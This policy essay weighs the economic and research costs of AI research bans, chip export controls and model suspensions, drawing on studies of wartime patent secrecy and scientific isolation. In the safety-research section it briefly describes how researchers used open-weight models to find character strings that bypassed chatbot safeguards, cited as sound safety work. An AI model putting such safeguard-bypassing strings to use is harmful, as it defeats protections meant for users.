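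Countries that stayed outside the treaty or broke it would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attacks on their data centres. The threat might deter some of them, but carrying it out against a nuclear power could start a war. Scher and his co-authors concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

Even willing governments would struggle to define the research they were banning. The draft treaty would restrict methods that "significantly" increase the abilities of general-purpose AI or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs. Researchers often can't tell whether a method will do either until they try it. The treaty would allow research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis, but a more efficient way to train a model on X-rays might also work for a general-purpose model.

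The treaty's technical body could change the boundaries as science advanced, and in an emergency its head could change them immediately, for 30 days. That would help inspectors keep up, but a researcher's project could be banned overnight. American judges objected to similarly broad discretion in the encryption cases. Scher's mechanisms would also enforce a rule that nobody has yet written in detail, since he leaves open exactly what governments should ban.

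For training runs above 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty partly avoids the problem by listing the methods that developers may use. Inspectors then only have to check whether a method is on the list, rather than judge whether an unfamiliar one is dangerous. Below 10^22 FLOP, where many new ideas begin, developers wouldn't have to show their code to anyone.

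## Measured costs of each approach

Most restrictions cost more in the work and trade they prevent than in inspectors and licensing offices. Nobody has measured this loss for a ban on AI research, because no country has tried one. Economists have measured it for other kinds of knowledge, mostly by studying what happened when a war or a law suddenly cut off a source of information. There are fewer careful studies of restrictions on chips and models, and many of the figures come from companies that want the rules changed.

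### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. An inventor who received such an order could not get a patent while it lasted and had no right of appeal. From 1941, disclosing the invention could also lead to two years in prison. The office issued about 11,200 orders, covering roughly one application in 25. In November 1945 it lifted nearly all the orders still in force.

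*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) measures how firms' patenting in a field changed from before World War II to after it, depending on the share of their wartime applications that the patent office had made secret. If that share rose from zero to 100%, a firm's chance of patenting in the field in 1946–50 fell by 27 percentage points. The drop was still 25 points in 1956–60, more than ten years after the secrecy orders ended.

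Small firms suffered most of this harm. The drop in 1946–50 was 67 points for firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war. Firms with contracts from the government's wartime research office showed no detectable drop, probably because they had a customer for inventions they couldn't sell to anyone else.

Gross then looked at how secrecy affected other inventors' work. An invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from 1945 only for months. He compared both with other patents from the same year and field. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those from 1940. The difference came mainly from patents filed three or four years after the original, and it faded after that. Secrecy seems to have reduced follow-up work for a few years, but not permanently.

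The secrecy also seems to have worked. New technical terms from the titles of secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, though this can't show whether spies had read the applications. The total harm may have been limited, since the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. However, Gross had no clean comparison group to test this.

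Besides restricting information, these orders withheld the patent and could keep a product off the market. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appear in the 1944 and 1946 catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10% of terms from patents that officials never considered for secrecy. An AI company that had to keep a training method secret could still sell access to the resulting model. Gross's figures for firms therefore probably overstate what AI companies would lose, and his figures for follow-up inventions are more relevant.

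Secrecy orders continued after the war, and a study of more recent ones finds a larger effect on follow-up work. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, examined orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a secret patent, so they counted citations to the older patents it built on. They matched these with patents from the same field and year that had been cited equally often until then. Secrecy cut follow-up inventions by 40% while it lasted, and the effect continued after officials lifted the order. Companies outside the defence industry showed a similar decline.

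### Scientists without foreign journals

The First World War split science into two camps. Journals from enemy countries arrived very late, conferences excluded the other side, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted Germans and their former allies. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) found that the share of citations going to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to work from scientists' home countries. Citations to the enemy's prewar research didn't fall in the same way, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the new work rather than unwilling to cite it.

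Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing scientists in the same country whose fields had relied on different sources. American biochemists had relied heavily on leading research from what became the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied more on research from home. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. The result held when the researchers allowed for wartime disruption specific to each country's camp and field, and when they left out chemists, who did much of the weapons research.

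Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, the more productive half of scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the less productive half.

*Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation* compares economists in China with economists in neighbouring regions after Google withdrew its search service from China. The Chinese economists' output fell by about 28%, and top scholars again lost more. This drop is about as large as the one caused by a world war, which is a little surprising because the papers themselves were still available. Other policies in China might explain part of it. *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* finds a persistent decline in innovation among Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge.

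### When secrecy costs little or helps

Openness can also reduce people's incentive to do the work. *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) tested this in a two-week contest in which 733 people wrote software for a computational biology problem. In some randomly assigned groups, everyone could see and reuse other people's unfinished solutions, while in others those solutions stayed secret until the end.

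People put in more effort and tried more varied approaches when they kept their work secret, but they produced better solutions at lower cost when they shared it. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the second finding, partly because there were few groups to compare. The trade-off seems more likely to hold elsewhere, and suggests that a short delay before publication could have some benefits for research.

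Whole fields can also grow under restrictions. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States introduced background checks and registration for scientists who worked with certain dangerous pathogens. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) found that more people published on anthrax and Ebola afterwards and more organisations worked together, but each paper cost two to five times as much. According to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, $1 million paid for an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and only three afterwards.

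The rules did not cause all of that increase. The government was also spending heavily on biodefence at the time, and new laboratories spend a lot before they publish anything. Still, a simple count of papers would have made the rules look harmless, or even helpful.

The effects of greater openness are consistent with the wartime studies. A 1999 law made the Patent Office publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation* reports that patenting and research spending then rose, although twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed earlier disclosure because they thought it would discourage inventors.

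### How far this applies to AI

These studies suggest that a broad ban on publishing AI research would probably do substantial harm. Losses of around 30% for people who depend on the restricted work appear in very different settings. The exact figure may not apply to AI, because AI researchers have other ways to learn, such as changing jobs or studying open-weight models. But these workarounds would reduce the ban's protection as well as its harm, because they would also let the knowledge reach the people the ban was meant to stop.

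A narrow ban could do far less damage, since secrecy orders covered only 4% of patent applications and their total damage may have been modest. However, the result about the top 1% of research counts against this idea, because a regulator would most want to restrict the methods that save the most compute, and other researchers most need those same methods. FlashAttention, for example, speeds up transformers that read X-rays as well as those that write malicious code.

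Academics and small AI companies closely resemble the small firms in Gross's study. A publication ban would deprive them of their main source of new methods, and academics would also lose the publications their careers depend on. The ban would change little for large AI companies, which already keep many methods secret and still earn money from them. If China responded with its own ban, American developers would lose access to methods like DeepSeek's.

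Whether lost research is a cost depends on the government's aim. If it wants to slow the whole field, a 30% drop in output is partly the intended result. These studies count the entire drop as a loss.

### Safety research and outside scrutiny

People who try to make AI safer read the same papers and use the same models as everyone else. In 2023 Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that bypassed chatbots' safeguards. The strings also worked on some closed models, including ChatGPT. Both attackers and the companies that needed to fix the flaw could use this method. Without open weights, the researchers would have had much more trouble finding the flaw.

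Exempting safety papers from a ban would probably be difficult. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop the technique of training a model on human ratings of its answers, partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes. The same technique later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. A censor in 2017 could reasonably have classed a paper on the technique as safety research, capabilities research or both.

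Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether restrictions work. Barnett's estimates of the compute behind past innovations, for example, relied on Meta's and DeepSeek's descriptions of how they trained their models. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much developers disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though no law forced developers to disclose so little. The size of the drop is imprecise because some of the questions and companies changed between the two years.

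Structured access preserves some scrutiny, because outsiders can still test a hosted model. But they can't examine its weights, and the company decides what they may do with it. In 2024 more than 350 researchers and others signed a letter asking AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue people who tested models in good faith. Such a promise would place very little burden on a company, and a government that restricts open weights could require it.

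Compute restrictions do less harm to research, as long as they apply only to large clusters. In a 2024 survey of 50 academic researchers, only about a tenth had access to H100s. A limit of 16 H100s would hardly affect most of them, although some safety research needs models near the frontier.

### Lost chip sales

Nvidia's accounts contain the clearest figures on the cost of chip controls. After the US government stopped sales of H20 chips in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion of stock and purchase commitments. It also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one. The lost sales are Nvidia's own estimate of what its customers would have bought, and Nvidia was lobbying against the controls.

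Neither figure measures the cost to society, because when chips are scarce, a sale that the government blocks in China often becomes a sale somewhere else. In the next quarter, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, and its total revenue was still 56% higher than a year earlier.

In 2024, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers had come under export controls of any kind, including controls unrelated to AI. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in stock market value in total, compared with what normal market movements would predict. That figure reflects what investors expected at the time rather than money already lost, but there were also actual declines in the suppliers' profits, employment and bank loans. The suppliers also dropped some Chinese customers whom the controls didn't target, presumably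 to be safe, and the economists found no sign that they moved their business to friendlier countries.

Industry forecasts deserve more suspicion. Boston Consulting Group predicted in a 2020 study, supported by the American chip industry's trade association, that the restrictions then in force would cut American companies' share of the world chip market from 48% to about 40% within three to five years. The restrictions became much stricter, yet the American share was still around half in 2024. The forecast was badly wrong about the total share, but it may have been right about the direction of the effect, because the boom in AI chips hid whatever damage the controls did.

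### Retaliation, substitution and privacy

China has responded to American controls by restricting exports of materials whose supply it dominates. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington extended its controls on chipmaking equipment and memory, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. Both metals are used in chips and optical equipment. A US Geological Survey model had predicted that a complete ban on both would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. China suspended the ban in November 2025. A longer ban on a more important material could cost much more, so retaliation is the hardest cost of chip controls to predict.

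Controls also encourage foreign buyers to find other suppliers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He has a strong incentive to blame American policy rather than Beijing's preference for Chinese chips. Some of the loss could be permanent, because engineers who have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips have less reason to return to Nvidia if the controls end.

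Nobody seems to have quantified the loss of privacy, which depends heavily on the design of the rule. Counting chips as they leave a factory reveals almost nothing about anyone, whereas a rule that makes cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, reveals who is building what. Tracking the location of chips reveals less but can still damage trust. In July 2025, after members of Congress had proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a back door, which Nvidia denied.

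### Models that a government can switch off

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 lasted 18 days, and no independent estimate of its cost seems to exist. Fable's users could still use older Claude models or competitors' models, so most of them lost only the difference between Fable and the next best model. Businesses that had built products around Fable lost more. Cloud service contracts commonly promise 99.9% uptime, which allows less than nine hours of downtime a year, and the suspension lasted almost 50 times as long.

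Foreign customers have the most reason to worry about another order, even though Anthropic shut out Americans as well. They can protect themselves by paying for a second supplier or running an open-weight model on their own computers, but both cost money every year, whether or not another order comes. This expense could easily exceed the cost of the 18 days, but it would be spread across thousands of company budgets and nobody would add it up.

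The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff for two weeks, while the company was trying to repair Fable. American AI depends unusually heavily on such people. The think tank MacroPolo found that, of the researchers at American institutions who wrote leading AI papers from 2022, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Many who came from abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom export rules normally treat like other Americans. Those who haven't might reasonably prefer an employer in a country where they can't lose access to their own work overnight. No study has yet shown that anyone left because of the order.

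As written, the order applied even to foreign safety testers, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. A rule meant to make a model safer should at least exempt the people who look for flaws in the model.

Restrictions on open-weight models weaken competition. The economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue estimated in 2025 that closed models cost about six times as much to use as open ones on OpenRouter, where open models then handled about 20% of the tokens. If open models disappeared and their users bought closed ones at existing prices, total spending there would rise by a fifth. Chinese models, most of them open, had a 61% share in mid-2026, and if open models had that share, spending would double. In practice, many customers would use AI less, and closed developers might raise their prices with fewer competitors. OpenRouter also isn't typical of the whole market.

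### Who gains power

AI computing power was becoming concentrated regardless of export controls. In a 2025 dataset of large AI clusters, Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of computing power had grown from 40% in 2019 to 80%, and that about three quarters of the total was in the United States. Export controls may have increased the American share, but they can't explain why companies overtook universities and governments.

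Restrictions add to this concentration when officials decide who gets an exception, as they did with Mythos 5. If a model can find software flaws that other models can't, a place on the approved list is very valuable. Officials would probably choose sensibly in most cases, but a company that had criticised the government might worry about being refused.

Secrecy rules favour companies that already know the secrets. Gross notes that they may even benefit from compulsory secrecy, because it keeps new competitors from learning what they know. A cap on the size of training runs is the main exception to this pattern, because it limits only the developers with the most chips and so could let smaller ones catch up. It would also give whoever enforces the cap a lot of power over the whole industry.

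### The same costs under different aims

Which option is cheaper depends on what a government wants, as a rough calculation shows. If governments banned publication of all new AI methods, and each of the roughly 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences became 30% less productive, like the American biochemists, the loss would equal the work of 21,000 full-time researchers. At $200,000 each, that is $4.2 billion a year. This is probably too low, since research is usually worth more than it costs.

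Suppose an export rule on chips blocked $8 billion of Nvidia's sales every quarter, or $32 billion a year, and half of that would have been profit. The cost would then depend on how many of the chips other customers bought instead.

| Share of the blocked chips that other customers buy | Nvidia's lost profit per year |
|---|---|
| None | $16 billion |
| 50% | $8 billion |
| 75% | $4 billion |
| 90% | $1.6 billion |

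The export rule is a cheaper way than the ban to keep a rival state behind if other customers buy at least about three quarters of the restricted chips, which seems likely when chips are scarce. Its cost also falls on one supplier and a fairly small number of Chinese buyers, whom the rule is meant to hurt. The ban would make 70,000 people less productive, including researchers in the country trying to stay ahead.

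If the aim is to slow AI everywhere, the ranking reverses. The export rule costs little because the chips are resold in another country, but they train models there instead, so the rule does not slow AI overall and would not be worth even $1.6 billion. Much of what the ban destroys is progress that the government wanted to prevent, so only the harm to medicine, safety research and other useful work counts as a cost. A cap on large training runs would be a fairer comparison than an export rule, but nobody has measured the value of the models it would prevent.

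Both look like poor value for stopping a small group from making a biological weapon, because the group needs few chips and no new training methods. A government could instead restrict only the most dangerous pathogen data. If 2,000 scientists needed those data and the rule doubled the cost of their research, the low end of what Dias and colleagues found, the loss would equal the work of 1,000 full-time researchers, or $200 million a year. That is about a twentieth of the cost of the broad ban, and the rule would not affect most AI researchers.
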